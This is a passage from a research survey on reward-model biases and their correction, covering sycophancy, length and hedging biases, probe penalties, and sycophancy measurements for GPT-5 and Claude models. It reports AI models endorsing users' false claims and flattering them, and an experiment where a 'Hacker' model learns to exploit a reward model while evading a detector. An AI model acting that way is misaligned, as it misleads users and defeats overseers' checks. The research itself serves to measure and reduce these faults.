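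Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated this loss, leaving a change of between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The reward models still usually preferred the plain version when they could identify the correct answer, but when they couldn't, they preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test set. The bias had therefore obscured a useful signal about the reward models' own uncertainty.

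Partial removal sometimes worked better than complete removal. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured whether the reward models preferred high confidence on the questions they could answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the AllenAI model, removing half (α = 0.5) raised it from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing everything lowered it to 0.10. The AllenAI model's confidence directions evidently contained both a bias toward confident language and information about correctness.

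DeBERTa also favoured the last option in multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy varied across positions with a standard deviation of 15 to 28 points, depending on the test. Removing the position directions reduced this to between 3 and 11 points. The recent models had smaller biases, and removal helped some of them but made no clear difference to Skywork-Llama-8B.

### Removing agreement

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added to each question a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. Among the questions the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, they counted how often it gave the suggested answer its highest score.

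| Reward model | Endorses a wrong suggestion | Endorses a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A reward model that ignored the user would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The recent models were less sycophantic than DeBERTa, but even the best endorsed nearly a quarter of the wrong suggestions.

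The researchers then built a probe from answers that adopt the user's suggestion and answers that don't, and removed the probe's direction. In the next table, "wrong" is again the share of wrong suggestions the reward model endorsed on questions it could answer unaided. "Right" is the share of correct suggestions it endorsed on questions it got wrong unaided. MMLU contains exam questions, PlausibleQA has factual questions with believable wrong options, and BIG-bench has varied reasoning tasks.

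| Reward model | Suggestion | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Wrong | 86.9 → 78.5 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 58.4 → 57.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 |
| | Right | 61.1 → 24.6 | 27.8 → 29.4 | 43.9 → 27.9 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Wrong | 59.6 → 42.2 | 34.6 → 35.9 | 33.6 → 31.0 | 54.5 → 30.2 |
| | Right | 69.1 → 24.7 | 35.5 → 37.5 | 18.6 → 14.1 | 65.9 → 26.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Wrong | 25.2 → 22.3 | 21.9 → 19.4 | 19.5 → 15.3 | 36.5 → 16.0 |
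| | Right | 35.3 → 26.9 | 45.2 → 38.2 | 36.9 → 20.7 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Wrong | 75.6 → 88.7 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 55.4 → 52.4 |
| | Right | 96.3 → 27.6 | 82.6 → 37.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Wrong | 51.0 → 46.9 | 23.9 → 22.3 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 |
| | Right | 50.2 → 29.0 | 43.4 → 38.3 | 27.3 → 22.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |

Endorsement of wrong suggestions fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, significantly so in 12, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate on BIG-bench fell by more than half. These results suggest that sycophancy has some linear component. But in all 12 of the significant cases, endorsement of right suggestions also fell significantly, and by more percentage points. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model endorsed wrong suggestions more often and right ones less often.

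Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users mislead the model and how often they help it. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BIG-bench, endorsement of wrong suggestions fell by 20.5 points and endorsement of right ones fell by 40.2 points. Counting only questions where users mislead the model about something it can answer or help it with something it can't, removal could raise accuracy only if the first kind is at least twice as common as the second.

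A simple calculation shows why removing the bias also causes errors. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 1 point to any answer. On a question the reward model can answer, the correct option leads by 0.5 points until the user suggests the wrong one, which then wins by 0.5. On a question it can't answer, a wrong option leads by 0.5 until the user suggests the correct one, which then wins by 0.5. Removing the bonus for agreement fixes the first case but spoils the second. No single bonus works for both, because it should be larger when the reward model's own answer is less reliable.

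This outcome also reflects how the researchers built the probe. It separates agreement from disagreement, so it wasn't meant to distinguish agreeing with a mistake from agreeing with a fact.

### Does one line capture the feature?

Fein and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't depend on the reward. They trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random answer from one group above a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

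| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Correct option in one position and in the others | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging comes closest to being a single direction. Length also fits well in the AllenAI model, where the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, but less well in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where a second classifier still reached 0.77. The activations in that model must encode length along more than one direction.

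The researchers classify length, hedging and position as simple biases, and sycophancy and writing style as complex ones. The evidence for putting style in the complex group is weak. Rewards correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models, with a correlation of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37 for one of the Qwen models. But after the researchers removed one direction, less information about style than about length remained in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

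The sycophancy row is also not comparable with the length row. It tests whether the activations distinguish harmful from helpful agreement, which they barely did in most of the models. It doesn't test whether agreement itself lies along one direction. A closer equivalent for length would be separating useful detail from padding, which might be equally hard.

### Penalizing a probe for wrong agreement

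A probe can be trained to penalize sycophancy without penalizing helpful agreement. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) first used only questions about opinions and counted every agreement as sycophantic. The probe learned to penalize all agreement, including agreement with the claim that the earth is round. They then added questions with a known answer and counted agreement with the user as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. About 400 examples from four datasets were enough to train a probe that classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.

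Papadatos and Freedman subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward, as in the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived. Removing a direction only eliminates its effect on the reward, whereas a developer who sets λ high enough can make the reward fall as the probe's score rises. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that, among answers to the same prompt, the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward.

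They tested the new reward on feedback about poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each poem once after the user said they liked it, once after the user said they disliked it, and once after the user gave no opinion. They measured sycophancy by how often the comment was more positive than the neutral one when the user liked the poem, minus how often it was when the user disliked it. In best-of-N sampling with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, this difference grew as N rose to 32 without the penalty and shrank with it.

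A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. The reduction without a penalty may have occurred because Starling-RM was trained only on synthetic preferences, although the model that produced them was itself sycophantic. Starling-RM may also have been too small to learn the bias.

These results are compatible with those of Fein and colleagues, because the test used poems, which have no correct rating, and so couldn't detect a loss of helpful agreement. The probe's training examples also included feedback on other poems, so the test didn't use a new kind of task. It is still unknown whether the probe's more careful definition of sycophancy avoids the trade-off on factual questions.

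### Agreement and praise inside language models

Penalizing only wrong agreement assumes that a network represents it differently from right agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference in language models. The paper compared three behaviours, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model could answer unaided. Sycophantic agreement repeats a user's false claim, genuine agreement repeats a true one, and sycophantic praise flatters the user whether or not the claim is true.

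They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. From layer 30 onward they became moderately similar again. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with a cosine below 0.2.

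To check that the model uses these directions, the researchers added each one to the activations and observed what the model wrote. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 points across layers, and changed each of the other two behaviours by no more than about 1 point. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

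The separation was weaker, but still present, on harder questions based on common misconceptions. The direction for sycophantic agreement affected its own behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others, and the direction for genuine agreement affected its own 2.9 times as much. In longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with only 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction.

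This seems to conflict with the last row of the classifier table, where right and wrong agreement were hard to tell apart. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference, since Fein and colleagues used only the final layer and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the clearest separation in the middle layers. Two of the five reward models were built on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models that showed the separation, so the distinction may still exist in their middle layers unless reward training erased it. Papadatos and Freedman also took their probe from a middle layer.

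Even a clean separation would not solve the whole problem. Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately excluded questions the model couldn't answer from their main experiments, and on such questions the model cannot reliably detect that the user is wrong. The loss of helpful agreement that Fein and colleagues reported occurred on questions of this kind. The direction for sycophantic agreement may also depend largely on whether the model detects that a statement is false, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty open.

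A correction for agreement with false claims may not reduce flattery, so developers have to measure the two separately. Sycophantic agreement may itself have several parts. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), earlier studies had not tried to divide it further.

### Do length and sycophancy overlap?

If length and sycophancy relied on the same activations, correcting one would change the other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the two biases overlap. One language model, the Hacker, learned to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small neural network, the Auditor, learned to tell from the reward model's activations whether a high-scoring answer was good or an exploit. The researchers did this for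 sycophancy, length and cheating on programming tests.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected length exploits, and one trained on length exploits also detected sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. These are close to their AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79 on the exploits they were trained to detect. Transfer between either bias and programming exploits was weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues think this pattern reflects how the exploits are arranged in the reward model's activations.

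The transfer does not show that length and sycophancy share a direction. The Auditor is non-linear, so it can combine many separate features. If the Hacker's sycophantic answers were also unusually long, an Auditor trained on them could have learned to detect length. It might also have learned to distinguish the Hacker's prose from the human-preferred answers used as good examples in training. That distinction would carry over between two kinds of prose but less well to code.

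The researchers then trained language models with PPO and multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer was good. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO raised sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%, while PPO with the Auditor raised it only to 36.4% and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. Answers grew from 142 to 341 tokens without the Auditor and to 157 with it. The sycophancy test measured whether a model kept a correct answer when the user disagreed, not whether it became less willing to accept valid corrections.

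The Auditors also reduced exploits they had not been trained on. One trained only on length lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained only on sycophancy shortened answers from 347 to 178 tokens. But an Auditor trained on programming also lowered sycophancy, to 54.8%, even though it was poor at detecting sycophancy. Some of the improvement must have a more general cause, perhaps that reducing many rewards weakens optimization.

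Exploits also spread between tasks. Training the Hacker only to cheat on programming tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and programming produced the strongest spillover of the three tasks. Yet the Auditors transferred worst between programming and the other two. An exploit can apparently spread from one task to another even when the reward model's activations for the two look different, so such spread is weak evidence that the tasks share activations.

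Other results suggest that the mechanisms are at least partly separate. Fein and colleagues removed most of the length bias in several reward models with one direction, but the same method did not cleanly remove harmful agreement. Beigi and colleagues needed a larger Auditor for sycophancy (35 million parameters) than for length (25 million) before performance levelled off, which suggests that sycophancy is harder to detect. Still, two biases can differ in complexity and partly overlap.

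A direct test would measure the angle between the length and agreement probes in the same layer of one reward model, then remove each direction in turn and measure the other bias. If the two directions overlap, removing the length direction should also change how often the reward model gives the highest score to an answer that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion, even when all the candidate answers are equally long.

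## How far do corrections in training remove sycophancy?

Corrections in training can make a reward model rely much less on a flattering phrase that researchers planted in its data. They have also reduced naturally occurring sycophancy, but some forms barely changed. OpenAI and Anthropic report large drops in sycophancy in their deployed models, though each new model differs from the previous one in many other ways.

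### Removing a planted phrase

Researchers who plant a bias in training data know exactly which answers contain it. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used questions in which the user suggests an answer but says they aren't sure. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%.

Ideally, adding or removing the phrase would never change the reward. Enforcing this directly would require counterfactual pairs, so they enforced a weaker condition that follows from it, which is that rewards should have the same distribution with and without the phrase. The reward model minimizes

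Bradley-Terry loss + λ · MMD(rewards with the phrase, rewards without it).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap between two groups in the average value of any function from a chosen family. Unlike a correlation, it can also detect differences in spread or shape.

One version of the method compares all the answers. A conditional version compares preferred answers only with each other, and does the same for rejected answers. Suppose preferred answers deserve one point and rejected answers zero, whatever their opening words. If answers with the phrase then deserve 0.8 points on average and answers without it 0.2, the first version can equalize the averages only by subtracting 0.6 points for the phrase, while the conditional version doesn't need to subtract anything.

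Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on each reward with PPO and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. The sycophancy score was 92.7% with the ordinary reward, 62.6% with the first version and 19.8% with the conditional one. The first version should have suppressed the phrase more strongly, but its penalty conflicts with the preference loss, so training may have produced a compromise between the two.

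The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper describes the score in two ways, as the share of prompts where any of the 50 answers contains the phrase and as the share where all of them do. If the score requires all 50, a model that used the phrase in 97% of its answers would score only about 20%. If one answer is enough, the same score means the model almost never used the phrase. Also, the user's suggestion was always correct in these prompts, so removing the phrase did not correct any false endorsement.

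In another experiment, the researchers planted a link between a review's topic and a positive rating. The conditional version of the method raised accuracy on restaurant reviews from about 70% to 98% but lowered it on film reviews from about 74% to 59%.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that forcing two groups of answers to have the same distribution of scores can distort the reward. They instead limit the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and the bias. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The objective is

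maximize I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ · I(prediction; bias).

The first term uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, a small classifier takes the difference between the two answers' activations and learns to predict which answer contains the phrase. The reward model's loss rises when the classifier gives a pair's true label a higher probability than labels taken from other pairs. Training alternates between the classifier and the reward model. The reward model computes its scores from these activations, so the scores can't contain more information about the phrase than the activations do.

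Li and colleagues inserted the same phrase in 20, 40 or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. Within those pairs, the phrase was in the preferred answer 30, 50 or 70% of the time. They then measured how often the reward model picked the better answer before and after adding the phrase to the worse one. The table shows the results for the 70% setting.

| Training pairs with the phrase | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
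|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% → 83.1% | 87.5% → 85.1% |
| 40% | 84.4% → 82.6% | 87.4% → 88.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

When 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, adding it to the worse answer lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the corrected model's by 1.0. When only 20% contained it, the correction did not reduce this drop in accuracy, although the corrected model was more accurate overall. The corrected model also sometimes still relied on the phrase. In one setting where 80% of the pairs contained the phrase, usually in the losing answer, adding it to worse answers raised the corrected model's accuracy from 88.0% to 92.2%.

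These results concern the reward only, because Li and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores in their sycophancy experiment.

### Why real agreement is harder to remove

A simple text search can find "Yes, you are right.", and deleting it leaves the rest of the answer intact. Both methods depend on knowing which answers contain the feature. But real agreement has no fixed wording, and a model can support a false belief by selecting favourable facts, softening a criticism or answering a question without challenging its premise. A judge has to know what the user got wrong to label such answers.

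Agreement is also often correct, so a reward model that ignores the user's view can lose useful information, which doesn't happen when it ignores a stock phrase. Fein and colleagues found this loss when they removed a direction for agreement.

Li and colleagues' other experiments show a similar contrast between planted and natural biases. They planted a preference for formatting by labelling bold or list versions of some answers as better than otherwise identical plain ones. The ordinary reward model then chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Their method reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. They did not plant a length bias, and their method reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.53 to 0.47, though some of the remaining correlation may be justified.

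### Reading and reversing the weight on sycophancy

To show what contributes to an answer's reward, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built it from separately scored behaviours:

r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

Each s is an answer's score for one behaviour, and each w is that behaviour's weight. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to help turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 such behaviours, including overstating certainty and giving overly harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these.

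A language model scores the answers. To score sycophancy, it compares each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance differs. Agreement alone doesn't count as sycophancy, because the tested model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion.

The researchers fitted the weights to rankings by three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, which were given the constitution as guidance. Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The study therefore found a natural tilt toward sycophancy only in Gemma's rankings, which are AI feedback, not human labels.

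Suppose a candid review of a poem scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0 for sycophancy, while a flattering review scores 0.7 for accuracy and 1 for sycophancy. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3, the flattering review has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.3 lowers the flattering review's total to 0.4 and leaves the candid review's at 0.9. A developer can make this change without collecting new preferences.

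For each prompt, Gaebler and colleagues selected the candidate answer that scored highest under the changed reward, then fine-tuned each model to imitate the selected answers. They then asked the models to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also narrowed for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions.

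Some of the gap remained even with strong penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. In the poem example, if the grader mistakenly gave the candid review the higher sycophancy score, a larger penalty would only make the flattering review win by more. They suggest averaging several gradings to reduce such errors.

A small gap doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since a model that gave every text a 3 would have no gap. Changing the weights on political views and helpfulness left scores for knowledge and instruction-following broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models did worse than their untrained versions. Reinforcement learning might exploit the reward in ways that selecting from fixed candidates does not, and Gaebler and colleagues leave that question open.

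### Training on synthetic examples and preference pairs

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on synthetic examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on what the user believes. If half the users in the examples accept a true claim and half reject it, their opinions don't help the model predict the answer it should give. Wei and colleagues made an early case for synthetic data in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). In *SWAY* (2026), Bhalla and Gligorić proposed fine-tuning on pairs of prompts that differ only in which answer the user leans toward. Examples with a fixed right answer are harder to write for personal advice, where there may be no single correct reply.

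*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares advice from models with advice from people. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image, which includes validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's framing of a problem. Each score is the percentage of a model's answers that show the behaviour minus the percentage of people's answers that do, so a score of zero means the model does it as often as people.

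Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B toward the human pattern. In each validation pair, the preferred answer matched the human responses to that prompt in whether it validated the user. They built pairs for indirectness and framing in the same way. The table gives the scores in percentage points before and after training on each kind of pair. "User at fault" refers to Reddit posts whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong.

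| Behaviour | Before | Validation pairs | Indirectness pairs | Framing pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: validation | +59 | −12 | +6 | +53 | +38 |
| General advice: indirectness | +73 | +36 | −4 | +67 | +11 |
| General advice: accepting the framing | +30 | +27 | +18 | +32 | +19 |
| User at fault: validation | +58 | −3 | +24 | +40 | +21 |
| User at fault: indirectness | +75 | +32 | +11 | +54 | +11 |
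| User at fault: accepting the framing | +35 | +23 | +17 | +41 | +29 |

Training on preference pairs that targeted excess validation or indirectness removed most of the targeted behaviour. Training on the framing pairs did not make the model less likely to accept the user's framing, and the indirectness pairs did more to reduce this acceptance. Small differences are uncertain because the scores from before training cover all the prompts, while the scores from after training cover only held-out prompts.

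The labels in common preference datasets don't explain why models accept users' framing so often. For advice questions in three such datasets, preferred answers validated the user slightly more often than rejected ones (38% vs. 33%), but accepted the user's framing about equally often (18% vs. 19%). Balancing the labels would therefore do little to stop models from accepting users' framing, and even training on pairs that explicitly penalized this did not work here.

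The main drawback may be a loss of warmth. After training on the validation pairs, the model was less likely than a human to validate someone who asked for general advice. Cheng and colleagues checked answer quality with a reward model and found no loss, but a reward model may not detect whether someone misses being comforted. They leave open how the corrections affect users' experience.

They also tested moral sycophancy, which means telling each side of the same conflict that it is not in the wrong. Llama 3 8B originally did this in 68% of conflicts, and in 75% after training on the indirectness pairs. The other three trained models usually failed to give a verdict, so their low scores are not evidence of improvement. In a separate experiment that limited answers to yes or no, training a model to value responsibility reduced its rate to 23%.

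### Changing the prompt

Prompts can lower sycophancy without changing the reward, but telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this instruction helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Asking the models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero in most of them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to judge disputes between the user and someone else. It favoured the user on average, but favoured the other person when told not to be sycophantic. Showing it the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's reduced the bias, though GPT-4.1 followed that verdict more often when the verdict favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it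 favoured the other person (76%).

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about three months after it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists lower sycophancy among the model's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the card's sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, which fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

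The real-traffic figures came from A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product over the same period, so a change in what people asked is unlikely to explain them. But the tests compared whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of any one part of the training. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 hallucinates less, follows instructions better and was trained with a new approach to safety. A model that makes fewer factual errors may also be harder for a mistaken user to mislead, even if nobody trained it against sycophancy.

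Cheng and colleagues tested both models independently. Except in the last two rows, the table shows how many percentage points each model scored above the human rate. The second-to-last row, for statements with unsupported assumptions, uses a baseline of 50% because the researchers had no human answers. The last row shows the share of conflicts in which the model told both sides that they were not in the wrong.

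| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: validation | +56 | +44 |
| General advice: indirectness | +78 | +32 |
| General advice: accepting the framing | +34 | +22 |
| User at fault: validation | +76 | +45 |
| User at fault: indirectness | +87 | +25 |
| User at fault: accepting the framing | +34 | +41 |
| Unsupported assumptions: accepting the framing | +34 | +45 |
| Both sides of a conflict: "not in the wrong" to each | 40% | 22% |

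GPT-5 gave much clearer guidance than a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and took both sides of a conflict less often, which supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement. But GPT-5 accepted the user's framing more often when the user was at fault, and accepted unsupported assumptions more often than any of the other ten models tested. The GPT-4o version used is older than the withdrawn update, so the comparison doesn't directly check OpenAI's figures.

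*GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against the obvious behaviour may only make sycophancy more subtle. The framing results are consistent with this concern, because a reply can sound direct and still leave a false assumption unchallenged. The results don't show that training against flattery caused the change.

### Claude models from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reported that the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in its Petri evaluations. Like OpenAI's figures, these compare whole models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 also assesses sabotage, awareness of being tested and many other behaviours. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties, but this general judgement doesn't show whether sycophancy rose or fell.

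Bhalla and Gligorić measured sycophancy in three Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, on questions with no agreed answer. Their score is

S = log₁₀(P₁ / P₀),

where P₁ is how often the model gives an answer when the user leans toward it, and P₀ is how often it gives the same answer when the user leans away from it. A score of zero means that the user's lean has no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model gives an answer ten times as often when the user leans toward it.

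On Reddit conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average score of the six models, 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.3), compared with 0.52 (about 3.3) for Mistral Large 3. But on debate questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.40 when the user sounded certain. The method of considering the opposite suggestion reduced this to 0.02. A low score on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee a low score on another. The study did not test Opus 4.1, so it can't confirm how much sycophancy fell between that model and the Claude 4.5 models.

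### Less warmth, more disagreement

Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI models, recounts users' complaints that GPT-5 seemed stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o had been more personable. Complaints posted online don't show how many users felt this way, and they may concern changes in tone unrelated to sycophancy.

OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. If so, a developer can restore some warmth without restoring the tendency to agree. This would fit Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that praise and sycophantic agreement have separate directions inside language models.

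Haiku 4.5 tended to disagree with the user, the opposite fault from sycophancy. On debate questions where the user sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, so it gave an answer less than half as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. The user's opinion therefore still affected its answers. The method of considering the opposite suggestion, which had helped most of the other models, made this tendency to disagree worse.

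A model can also become less sycophantic by refusing valid corrections. Suppose users dispute 1,000 of its answers, 700 of which are right. Before training, the model gives way in 40% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. If it always adopts the correct answer when it accepts a valid correction, it ends with 660 correct answers. After training, the two rates fall to 10% and 40%, and it ends with 750 correct answers. But if only 400 of the disputed answers were right, the same change would lower the final number from 720 to 600. A test that includes only mistaken users would show the same improvement in both cases.

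Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence while it was considering the opposite suggestion. It changed its answers when the prompt included evidence for or against a claim, but the user's confidence alone had almost no effect. Because this result comes from a change to the prompt, a model trained against sycophancy would need the same check.

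## What harm remains after a bias has been corrected?

A model trained on a corrected reward can be less accurate than one trained on the biased reward. In the experiment that introduced bias substitution, a penalty for length made a model's answers a sixth shorter and lowered its accuracy on trivia questions by 15 percentage points. Correcting for length also leaves every other error in the reward in place. Researchers don't yet know whether the harm from those errors comes mainly from a few more biases that they could identify and remove, or from optimizing hard against any imperfect reward.

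### Where developers fit a correction and where it has to work

To correct a length bias, a developer usually estimates it on a fixed set of answers, subtracts it from the reward, and checks the result on similar answers. A good result on the fixed set is partly guaranteed, because the developer chose the correction to remove the relation between reward and length there. The policy then trains on the corrected reward and begins to write different answers, and the relation can return among those.

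A simulation by Lamparth and colleagues shows how much a correction depends on the fixed set of answers used to fit it. The reward rises with length but also contains a squared term, so the apparent bias depends on how long the answers are. When the researchers fit the correction on answers of typical length, it subtracts 1.0 points per unit of length. When they fit it on answers that average 1.5 units shorter, it adds 1.4 points per unit. The first correction lowers the true quality of the trained policy's answers by 0.10 points, and the second raises it by 0.14.

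The researchers sort outcomes by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy the uncorrected reward would have produced. They ask whether true quality rises or falls, and whether the average level of any other spurious feature changes.

| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
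| True quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can lower accuracy because it is too strong or because the feature it targets carries useful information. A developer can distinguish the two by trying weaker corrections. If subtracting half of the estimated bias raises accuracy and subtracting all of it lowers accuracy, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers accuracy, the feature probably carries useful information.

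The right-hand column includes changes for better or worse, so a length correction that also made a model less overconfident would count as a success with a side effect.

### Why test scores can't tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed test answers can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score is calculated using the true quality of every answer.

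Suppose answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The reward model scores an answer by adding the three, but only quality should count. The three features are uncorrelated in the test answers, so the correction removes exactly the length term and leaves confidence plus quality.

The effect of removing length from the reward depends on the starting model's own answers. If the features of those answers follow a bell curve, training changes the average of each feature by exactly β times its covariance with the reward. Removing length therefore changes average confidence and average quality by −β times each one's covariance with length. The table shows four starting models at β = 1. It follows the published proof, except that the sign of one correlation is reversed so that shorter answers tend to sound more confident.

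| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one unit in every row. The test answers, the reward and the correction are also the same in every row, so any score based on them is too. A developer has to look at what the trained policy writes to learn which row applies.

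The proof requires test answers that differ from the starting model's own. If the test set is a sample of the starting model's answers, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by e^(βr) to predict the trained policy's averages. This estimate is poor when training favours rare answers. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers scores 10 points above the rest. At β = 1, that answer will make up 69% of the trained policy's output, but a sample of 1,000 answers from the starting model has a 90% chance of missing it.

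Rankings also don't show changes in the size of the rewards. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the reward on the test answers from 1.73 to 1.41. Some developers rescale rewards to a fixed standard deviation during PPO. If the spread shrinks by the same proportion on the training answers, rescaling gives confidence and quality 22% more weight than before. The correction for length would then strengthen the push toward confidence, even though the reward model scores confidence the same way as before.

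Test scores can still be useful, because the proof only concerns what they can guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the resulting policies' performance under best-of-N, and 0.61 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues had earlier compared four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the PPO policy with the lowest average on later tests. But those averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs.

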